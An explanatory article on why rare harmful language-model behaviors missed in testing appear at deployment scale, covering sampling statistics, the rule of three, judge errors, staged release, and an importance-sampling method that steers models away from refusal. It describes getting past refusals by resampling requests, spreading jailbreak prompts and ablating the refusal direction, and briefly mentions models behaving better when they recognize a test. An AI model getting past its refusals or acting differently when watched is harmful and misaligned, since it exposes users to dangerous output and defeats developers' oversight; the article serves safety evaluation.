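# Rare language model behaviors at deployment scale

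## Why a behavior unseen in testing can appear every day in use

A rare language model behavior is something a language model does on only a small fraction of the occasions when it could. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that writes text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. The behaviors that worry developers include giving someone working instructions for a dangerous chemical and, when the model can act on a computer, taking unrequested steps to gain power. Developers train models to avoid these behaviors and test them before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, describes how a failure too rare to appear in a test set of hundreds to thousands of queries can still appear in public use, where models process billions of queries a day.

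Elementary probability mostly explains why a behavior unseen in testing can appear every day in use, but the explanation depends on the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same question.

### A response is a random draw

Given a query, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the response ends. Two people who type the same question therefore get two draws from the same distribution of responses. The two responses usually differ in wording and occasionally in substance.

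The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the query and on the tokens before it. For a query $x$ and a response $o$ of $L$ tokens,

$$P(o \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(o_t \mid x, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}).$$

Any particular long response is extremely improbable. A response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, yet the model produces some such response every time. "Rare" therefore has to describe a kind of response, such as all those that contain usable instructions for a poison. The probability of that kind is the sum of the probabilities of every response in it.

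When someone asks for those instructions, a well-trained model puts nearly all its probability on words that open a refusal, but a little remains on words that open a helpful answer. Suppose the response starts helpfully one time in 1,000, and one in ten of those responses goes on to give the instructions, while the rest turn back into refusals or stay vague. The harmful answer then has a probability of one in 10,000, so someone who sent the query 10,000 times would get one harmful response on average. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary. Each token changes the odds for the tokens after it, so an unlikely opening can make a harmful continuation far more likely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found real queries for which a harmful response appeared only after 10,000 or more draws.

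How much randomness there is depends on a setting called temperature. Before it has probabilities, the model has a score $z_i$ for each possible next token $i$, and the software converts scores into probabilities with the formula

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the software uses the probabilities exactly as the model learned them. A lower temperature moves probability toward the tokens that were already likely, and a higher one moves it toward the unlikely ones. Take a choice between two tokens, one of which has a probability of one in 10,000 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ its probability falls to about one in 100 million, and at $T = 2$ it rises to about one in 100. As the temperature approaches zero the software always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding, and the same query gives the same response every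 time, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

Greedy decoding removes chance from the response, but it can still produce harmful text. Each query produces the behavior either always or never, and a query whose most probable response is harmful will fail for everyone who sends it. A test at temperature zero is also a poor guide to a service that runs at a higher temperature, because it shows only the one response that greedy decoding selects for each query.

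The quantity that describes a query at any temperature is its elicitation probability: the probability that one response to that fixed query shows the behavior in question. Jones and colleagues write it as

$$p_{\text{ELICIT}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[B(o) = 1],$$

where $\mathcal{D}(x)$ is the model's distribution of responses to the query $x$, and $B(o)$ equals 1 if the response $o$ shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. A judge, a program that is usually another language model, supplies the value of $B$. Anyone can estimate the elicitation probability by drawing many responses to the query and counting the share that the judge flags. A single response gives a yes or a no. The elicitation probability is a number between 0 and 1, and two queries that both got a refusal in testing can have elicitation probabilities that differ a thousandfold.

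### Rare queries and rare responses

A behavior can be rare in use because the queries that trigger it are rare, or because it is an unlikely response to ordinary queries.

Two models can each produce a behavior in one response per million overall but differ in their elicitation probabilities, the chance that a given query triggers the behavior. In one model, the probability is 1 for one query in every million and 0 for all others. In the other, it is one in a million for every query. If each user sends one query, the two models' logs would contain the same number of bad responses.

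Two models that each fail about once per million responses in real use can behave quite differently in testing. One fails every time it receives a certain rare query, while the other fails at random on any query. Suppose an evaluation takes 1,000 random queries from real use and draws 10,000 responses to each. The first model almost certainly passes, because there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the set includes a triggering query, and repeating the other queries reveals nothing. The second model should fail about ten times in the ten million responses. If a user then reports a failure and the developer reruns the user's query, the first model fails again. The second model refuses, and the developer may well conclude that the user made a mistake.

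Real models mix rare queries with rare responses. If one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability (the chance that a response shows the behavior) of one in 100, these queries alone produce the behavior at an average rate of one in a million. Jones and colleagues find that many queries have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, and that the queries with the largest ones often carry much of the risk. Angell and colleagues treat inputs and outputs as separate axes of safety testing and argue that most existing work covers only inputs, with testers collecting varied or adversarial prompts and sampling one or a few responses to each. That approach suits a model whose failures come from rare queries, but it can badly understate the failure rate of a model whose failures are rare responses to queries already in the test set.

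For many dangerous topics, both the query and a harmful answer to it are rare. If one query in 100,000 asks for a particular poison, a service that answers a billion queries a day gets 10,000 such requests. If each request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the service will give one such answer a day on average.

### How large deployment is

OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini app passed a billion users in October. Google counts monthly users, so its total includes people who open the app only once in four weeks, whom OpenAI's weekly count might miss.

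The latest public daily message total for ChatGPT appears to date from mid-2025, when 700 million weekly users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* takes these figures from a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers topics, age groups and country rankings but gives no daily total.

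ChatGPT may now receive roughly 4.3 billion messages a day, assuming its 1.2 billion weekly users each send 3.6 a day, the mid-2025 average. The average was 3.3 in December 2024, when ChatGPT handled one billion queries a day, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*, and had 300 million weekly users, according to a table in the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (IT之家, 2026). The true figure could be higher, since people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, or lower, because a recent surge of new users pulls the average down.

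The number of messages also understates the number of responses. OpenAI's "dots", which Mediasat describes as always-on personal agents, act without a prompt from the user, and an agent may call the model many times for one task. Businesses also use models through programming interfaces. According to Rijo, Google's alone processes nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. If each call took 10,000 tokens, an arbitrary and fairly generous allowance, that would be more than four billion calls a day. A round one billion responses a day is therefore a cautious stand-in for deployment scale, the number of responses a model gives in real use.

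Tests contain far fewer queries than a widely used model receives. Angell and colleagues took 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a widely used set of harmful requests. At its mid-2025 rate, ChatGPT received that many messages in about a hundredth of a second, and a test of 1,000 queries would match about a thirtieth of a second of traffic.

A test can miss a failure because it is too small or because its queries differ from what users send. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can reduce this difference but cannot show how use will later change. To isolate the effect of scale, they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even under that assumption, a test of 1,000 queries can miss a behavior that appears when users send many more.

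### One in a million, a billion times a day

Let each response show a behavior with probability $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, one in a million, and let the model give $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ responses. The expected number of bad responses is $n\varepsilon = 1$. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n = 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63.$$

So a batch of a million has a 63% chance of containing the behavior at least once. About 37% of such batches contain no cases, but the average is still one because some contain two or three. In a footnote that uses the same numbers, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one harmful output by the average, $n\varepsilon$, and get 1. That approximation works only when $n\varepsilon$ is far below 1, but they are correct that such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average.

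At a billion responses a day the distinction stops mattering. The expected number is 1,000 a day, or one about every 86 seconds. If the responses are independent, the daily count will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100, and the chance of a day with none is about one in $10^{434}$. The same arithmetic for other rates, with a test of 1,000 responses alongside, looks like this:

| Rate per response | Chance that the test shows at least one case | Expected cases a day at a billion responses |
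|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a behavior occurs in one of every million responses on average, about 999 out of every 1,000 tests that sample 1,000 responses each would miss it. At a billion responses a day, it would then occur about 1,000 times on the first full day of use.

The expected counts hold even if cases cluster, but the percentages assume that responses are independent. In real use, cases cluster because people copy prompts from one another. If a prompt that defeats a model's refusals spreads on a forum, thousands of people may send it in one afternoon, and a behavior that averages ten cases a day over a year could be absent for months and then appear all at once. Using a single rate for every response is also a simplification. When the rate varies by query, the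 chance of at least one case across $n$ queries is $1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of the $i$-th query. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and it can be high even when every $p_i$ is tiny.

### Drawing many responses without choosing among them

A service may sample a billion responses a day from a model, but it sends each one to whoever asked, without comparing them and selecting the best. As the service grows, the share of bad responses stays the same while their number rises.

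Search can make a rare behavior more or less common. In best-of-n selection, a simple form of search, a system draws $n$ responses to one query, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. When the elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and $n$ is 10,000, the result depends on how the behavior affects the score. If responses that show the behavior score highest, the system keeps one 63% of the time. If the score is unrelated to the behavior, the probability stays at one in 10,000. If responses that show the behavior reliably score lowest, the system keeps one only when all 10,000 draws show it, which almost never happens. Without search, if 10,000 people each send the query once, one of them gets the behavior on average.

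Users can find a rare behavior by resending a refused request until they get a response they judge successful. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes a hypothetical jailbreak (a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals) that appears ineffective over thousands of attempts in testing but succeeds after perhaps a million in use.

The difference in scale between testing and use matters for the prior-anchoring argument. According to this argument, limited search finds only outputs that are still probable under the model's prior, which is its distribution of outputs before any selection, and such outputs are therefore safe. But a service that samples from the prior a billion times a day, without any search, still exposes users to kinds of output with a probability of one in a billion.

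## What a clean test result can and cannot rule out

A developer who samples a million responses and finds no failure can put an upper limit on the failure rate. Let $p$ be the probability that a response fails, and suppose that the $m$ test responses are independent draws from the same distribution as real use. All of them come out clean with probability $(1-p)^m$. That probability shrinks as $p$ grows, and it reaches 5% when

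$$(1-p)^m = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

After $m$ clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/m$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. If the true rate were higher than $3/m$, all $m$ tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero.

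After $m$ clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is $3/m$. For a million clean tests that is three in a million, which at a billion responses a day still allows up to an average of 3,000 failures a day. Getting that limit below one a day takes about 3 billion clean tests, or three days of traffic.

| Clean responses in the test | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a billion responses |
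|---|---|---|
| 313 | 1 in 105 | 9.5 million |
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 5.7 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The two smallest sizes are those of StrongREJECT and AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, argues that such sets are still informative about common failures. If someone considers failure rates of one in 100 prompts and one in 200 equally likely, 520 clean prompts should lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result should lower it only to about 44%.

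A clean record can also serve to predict the next stretch of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no view about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

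so the odds of another equally long clean stretch are even. With responses in place of hours, a million clean tests give about a 0.1% chance of a clean first day at a billion responses. This observer gives no weight to the possibility that the failure rate is exactly zero. A developer with good reason to think the model can't produce the behavior at all would expect better, but most of that confidence would come from the reason and very little from the test.

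### Kinds of failure nobody listed

The rule of three applies to a behavior the tester has named in advance. Users also run into failures nobody thought to look for, and Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a method that can estimate how often that happens. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) dates their work to the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking center. Geneticists now use the method to estimate how many more genomes they must sequence to find a given share of human variation.

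Suppose each response belongs to one kind, and kind $i$ has probability $p_i$. Harmless responses can all count as one very common kind. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in $m$ responses is $\sum_i m\,p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1}$. The probability that the next response belongs to a kind absent from the first $m$ is, on average, $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^m$. Divide the first sum by $m$ and the two differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term, which is close to 1 for rare kinds. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore

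$$P(\text{next response is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{m},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a million test responses contain 12 such kinds of failure, the estimate is 12 in a million, or about 12,000 responses a day showing a kind of failure not yet seen. It leaves open whether those responses would belong to three new kinds or to thousands, and how much harm they would do.

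Chance alone could easily have made the count 8 or 16, which would move the daily figure by several thousand. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is far weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about $0.61/m$, which for a million responses is a typical error of about 0.0008, or 780,000 responses a day. That is too pessimistic here, because the worst case arises when a sample is full of kinds seen once or twice. The estimate also depends on how testers sort failures into kinds. Twelve answers about twelve different poisons are 12 kinds seen once if each poison counts separately. If they all count as "poison instructions", they are one kind seen 12 times and add nothing to the estimate. An unlisted failure is counted only if someone recognizes it as a failure, which a judge that checks only for listed behaviors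 won't do.

### When test queries differ from real ones

Both methods assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Suppose a model fails only in one language, once in every 1,000 responses, and that language makes up 0.1% of traffic. At a billion responses a day, the model fails 1,000 times daily. A test with no queries in that language will show no failures, however large it is.

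Kaur measured how far public test sets are from ordinary use by comparing two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A second measure, which compares meaning, gave almost the same gap. A gap is expected because the test prompts were written to be harmful. Kaur notes that the comparison doesn't show how closely they resemble real attacks, since no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. A set of harmful requests may well overstate the failure rate on ordinary traffic while missing the attacks that people invent.

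Replaying past conversations through a new model, as OpenAI has done, narrows the gap between testing and deployment but doesn't eliminate evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in deployment, and taking more samples from the same test won't reveal the difference.

### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

Suppose a judge never misses a real case but wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and the behavior's true rate is one in a million. Both numbers are invented. In a million responses the judge raises about 1,001 flags, and one of them is real. In general, if the judge catches a share $s$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses, the share of flags that are real is

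$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f(1-p)}.$$

With this judge, 91% of flags are correct if the behavior occurs once in 100 responses, and half are correct if it occurs once in 1,000. Below that rate, false alarms outnumber the real cases.

To subtract the false alarms, the developer would need to know their rate very precisely. If the rate is between 0.9 and 1.1 per 1,000, the expected number of false alarms in a million responses is between 900 and 1,100, and the developer could not distinguish one real case within that range. Estimating the rate to within 0.1% of its value would take about a million false alarms, and so about a billion responses already known to be harmless.

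If a judge wrongly flags one response in 1,000, a "clean" result on a million-response test means that reviewers read about 1,000 flagged responses and dismissed every one. People can review 1,000 flags, but a billion responses would produce a million. A second judge with the same error rate would cut the million to about 1,000 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two language models are likely to misjudge the same confusing responses, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

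Judges also miss some failures. If a judge catches only half of them, the rule-of-three bound doubles from $3/m$ to $6/m$, and a million clean tests are then consistent with up to 6,000 failures a day. If it misses every failure of some kind, for example because it doesn't recognize an unusual way to make a poison, clean results put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure, so a prediction of failures per day means little without that definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts failures in use by multiplying a measured failure rate by the volume of queries, under three definitions of failure. The narrowest covers only harmful responses, the next adds every response that fails to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish.

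### Failures that come in clumps

A million responses carry much less information when they answer only a few queries. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of responses per query. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if responses to the same query are no more alike than responses to different ones, and 1 if all responses to the same query share the same outcome. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 responses to each of 100 queries, and $\rho$ is only 0.01. The design effect is about 101, so the million responses are equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones. Drawing more responses to the same 100 queries could not raise that figure above 10,000.

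Kaur's example of the problem comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. The evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts that produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. For one of the four, about half of the sampled responses were bad. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, the rate that matters to users.

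Failures in use also clump because every copy of a model that a service runs has the same weights (the numbers set by training), and many copies share a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation). Suppose a faulty system prompt goes live on one day in 100 and makes the model fail once in 10,000 responses that day, and the model never fails on the other 99 days. The long-run average is one failure in a million, but at a billion responses a day, the failures arrive 100,000 at a time. A million test responses drawn under the usual prompt will show none of them. The tester has sampled a million responses but only one system prompt, so the formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of system prompts that are faulty.

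Engineers of critical software once hoped to avoid impractically long testing by having separate teams each write a version of the same program, with a vote to settle disagreements. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini offer one explanation, which is that some inputs are hard, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. There is much less reason to expect independent failures from two copies of one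 language model than from two programs by different teams, so a copy that checks another copy's work will probably miss many of the same errors.

### The same limit in aircraft, cars and medicines

Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

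Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues, because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the fix doesn't fully apply afterward. The same caution applies to a language model retrained after each bad finding.

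According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A developer can test a language model faster than flight software by running many tests at once. Generating three billion responses takes roughly as much computing as three days of service. Butler and Finelli recognized that fast testing could in principle establish very low failure rates, but warned that somebody must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A developer who can't get billions of responses judged has to extrapolate from fewer, for example with extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Butler and Finelli's objection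 to extrapolation also applies here, because a statistical model that fits measurable failure rates may be wrong at lower ones.

The same arithmetic applies to testing autonomous cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, starts from the death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three ($3/1.09 \times 100$ million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

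Drug regulators plan for the fact that clean trials can't rule out rare harms. For drugs that treat long-term conditions that aren't life-threatening, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends trials with about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 who take the drug for six months and 100 who take it for a year. An international guideline that the FDA publishes notes that if none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, the true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%. By the same rule, a trial of 1,500 people with no such events can't rule out a rate of one in 500, which would mean 2,000 events among a million patients. The FDA says that no trial before approval can be large enough to detect every problem, and it expects some risks to emerge only when tens of thousands or even millions of people take the drug.

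Doctors and patients report only some of the harm they see after a drug is approved. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises companies against using the rate of such reports to classify how common a side effect is. For an effect that appeared only after approval, companies should instead apply the rule of three to the number of people they studied. The resulting estimate can be too high. If the trials had 1,500 people, a reaction reported by a handful of patients among millions may be classified as one that could affect up to one in 500.

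### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This provides a larger sample of real queries, and the users in it bear the risk. At a billion responses a day, a 1% rollout produces 10 million. A behavior that occurs in one in a million responses would appear about ten times on the first day, and the chance of it not appearing that day is about one in 22,000. A behavior ten times rarer would have a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 99.9% chance of appearing within a week.

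A week at 1% gives 70 million responses. If all are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 23 million, which would still allow up to 43 failures a day at full scale. Lowering that to one a day would take 300 days of clean responses at 1%. However, releasing at 1% exposes far fewer people to failures while the developer is still looking for them. A one-in-a-million behavior would occur about 70 times during a week at 1% and 7,000 times during a week of full release.

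Each expansion of a rollout also goes beyond the evidence from the previous stage. After a clean week at 1%, a week at 10% could still bring up to 30 failures by the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior view would give the second week only a 1 in 11 chance of also being clean.

These figures assume that the developer notices every failure. The judge that wrongly flags one response in 1,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms a day at 1%, alongside the ten real cases. If monitoring catches only a tenth of real cases, the developer would see a behavior with a rate of one in 10 million about once every ten days, and might easily see none in a week. The first users may also differ from later ones, particularly if they volunteered, and a week may be too short for people to find and share a prompt that gets past the model's refusals.

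Staged release suits failures that each do limited harm, such as a rude or mistaken answer. If a single case could cause a disaster, the developer would discover the behavior in the first stage only after it had happened, so they must estimate its probability before any user has access.

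## Experiments that ask the same question ten thousand times

Sending one query thousands of times shows whether a refusal is almost certain or only the most likely response. Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) did this with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, worded plainly and without jailbreaks. They sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1 from each of five openly available models trained to refuse such requests (3.13 million responses per model). A small language model, which StrongREJECT's creators had fine-tuned to judge responses, scored each one 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they also collected one response per request with greedy decoding.

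| Model | Requests with a harmful response under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to five requests under greedy decoding and to about 232 when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the count rose from one to 56. The model gave no harmful response to the other 257 requests, so by the rule of three, the probability of eliciting one is probably below 3 in 10,000 for each of them.

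Which model looks safer also depends on the number of samples. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. This is probably because Llama-3.1-8B fails very rarely on many requests, while Qwen2.5-7B fails more often on fewer requests.

The table's two columns differ in temperature as well as number of draws, but temperature probably matters less. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Average compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), perhaps because the text was less coherent. Even with only 20 responses per request, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one verdict, depending on the model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Judge noise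 alone accounted for at least nine of the 81 requests whose verdict changed for one model at temperature zero.

Judge errors matter more in the experiment with 10,000 draws, because a single flag is enough to count a request as a failure. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one response to a request that the model refuses all 10,000 times. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit in which people labeled 6,642 responses that the same StrongREJECT judge had flagged. In one comparison, an attack that draws up to 10,000 responses per request had the highest success rate by the judge's count and the lowest after a correction for false alarms. That attack also scrambles characters in the request, which probably produces stranger responses than plain requests do, so the judge may have been more accurate for Angell and colleagues. Still,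 the figures in the right-hand column are probably somewhat too high. The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses to a request before counting it as a failure.

### Reweighting samples from an altered model

Measuring a rate of one in a million by brute force takes millions of draws for every request. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing from an altered model that shows the behavior often and then correcting for the alteration. With $P$ for the original model's probabilities and $Q$ for the altered model's,

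$$p_{\text{ELICIT}}(x) = \sum_o P(o \mid x)\,B(o) = \sum_o Q(o \mid x)\,\frac{P(o \mid x)}{Q(o \mid x)}\,B(o).$$

The second sum only multiplies and divides by the same quantity, but it is an average over the altered model's responses. Each harmful response counts for the ratio $P/Q$, called its weight, where in ordinary sampling it would count for 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $k$ responses from the altered model.
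2. Have the judge mark the harmful ones.
3. For each harmful response, multiply out its token probabilities under both models and divide the original's result by the altered model's.
4. Add up these weights and divide by $k$.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response to some request once in 10,000 draws, the altered model gives one in half of its draws, and the alteration raised the probability of every harmful response by the same factor, 5,000. Each harmful response then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A thousand draws from the altered model contain about 500 harmful responses, which gives the correct estimate for the original model, $500 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000 = 0.0001$. The random error in this estimate is typically about 3%. A thousand draws from the original model would most likely contain no harmful responses, and it would take about ten million draws to reduce the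 error to 3%.

The example works so well because the weights are all equal. Now suppose harmful answers come in two forms. The original model gives a plain answer with probability 0.00002 and an answer disguised as fiction with probability 0.00008, so the total is still one in 10,000. The altered model gives the plain answer half the time and the disguised one once in 10,000 draws. A plain answer then has a weight of 0.00004 and a disguised one a weight of 0.8. About nine in ten runs of 1,000 draws contain no disguised answer, and their estimates come out near 0.00002, five times too low. Most of the other runs contain one, which adds 0.8/1,000 and makes the estimate about eight times too high. The estimates average out to the correct value over many runs, but a tester usually does only one.

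The tester would also have no warning. In a run without a fictional answer, all the weights are equal and the usual formula reports an error of about 3%. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, caution against judging convergence by the variance of the sample for this sort of reason. They prove that estimating the probability of a rare event takes roughly

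$$k \approx \exp\big(D(P_{\text{harm}} \,\|\, Q)\big)$$

samples, where $P_{\text{harm}}$ is the original model's distribution restricted to harmful responses. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over those responses of $\log(P_{\text{harm}}/Q)$. In the example with equal weights the formula gives 2. With the fictional answers it gives about 1,100, which is too optimistic, since fictional answers appear only once in 10,000 draws. The result is sharp only when the logarithms of the weights vary little.

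With far fewer samples than the formula requires, the estimate is likely to fall well below the true probability, which in a safety test would make the model look safer than it is. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that this happens because the rare, heavily weighted samples that account for most of the probability have not yet been drawn.

If the altered model could never produce the fictional answer, no number of samples would correct the estimate. The altered model therefore has to give some probability to every response the original can give, or at least to every harmful one. Statisticians sometimes cap the weights to stabilize an erratic estimate, as *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes, but here a cap of 0.01 would keep the average estimate near 0.00002 however many samples the tester drew.

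### Steering the model away from refusal

Angell and colleagues needed an altered model that complies often but otherwise resembles the original. They used activation steering, which requires no retraining. As a language model processes text, each layer reads and updates a long list of numbers for every token, and steering changes these numbers as the model runs. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that one direction in the space of these numbers largely controls whether a model refuses.

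To find that direction, Angell and colleagues averaged the numbers over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position they examined. They kept the one whose removal made the model comply with other harmful requests while barely changing its responses to harmless ones, and whose addition made it refuse harmless requests. With $r$ as that direction and $h$ as the list of numbers, the altered model computes

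$$\tilde{h} = h - \lambda\, r r^{\top} h,$$

where $\lambda = 0$ leaves the model unchanged and $\lambda = 1$ removes the direction completely. Complete removal produces the most harmful responses, but it also moves the model furthest from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. They often used a value below 1.

They had two more ways to keep the altered model close to the original. One was mixing, in which the software samples each token from a blend that gives the original model a share $\alpha$ and the steered model the rest. The ratio of a token's original probability to its blended probability then can't exceed $1/\alpha$, so the altered model can write anything the original can. But the weights, which are products of these ratios, can still be very uneven. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each token's ratio is at most 2, but the product over 100 tokens could in principle reach $2^{100}$,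 about $10^{30}$.

The other is switching, in which the steered model writes only the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. Switching suits the way refusals fail. The model in the earlier example opens helpfully once in 1,000 responses and follows through in a tenth of those. If the steered model opens helpfully half the time and the original model then takes over, 5% of the responses are harmful, each with a weight of 0.002, and the estimate is again one in 10,000.

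The ideal altered model would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original gives them. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability itself, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from such a model directly, so Angell and colleagues looked for the closest match on a grid of settings for the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. They took 10% of the requests and drew responses under randomly chosen settings. They then scored each candidate setting $\phi$ by

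$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(o_i \mid x)}{Q_{\text{rand}}(o_i \mid x)}\,B(o_i)\,\log Q_\phi(o_i \mid x),$$

where $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the random mixture that produced the responses. The lowest score goes to the setting that gives the most probability to the harmful responses the original model is most likely to write. Scoring a setting means computing probabilities for existing text, so it takes no new samples. The winning setting then served for every request.

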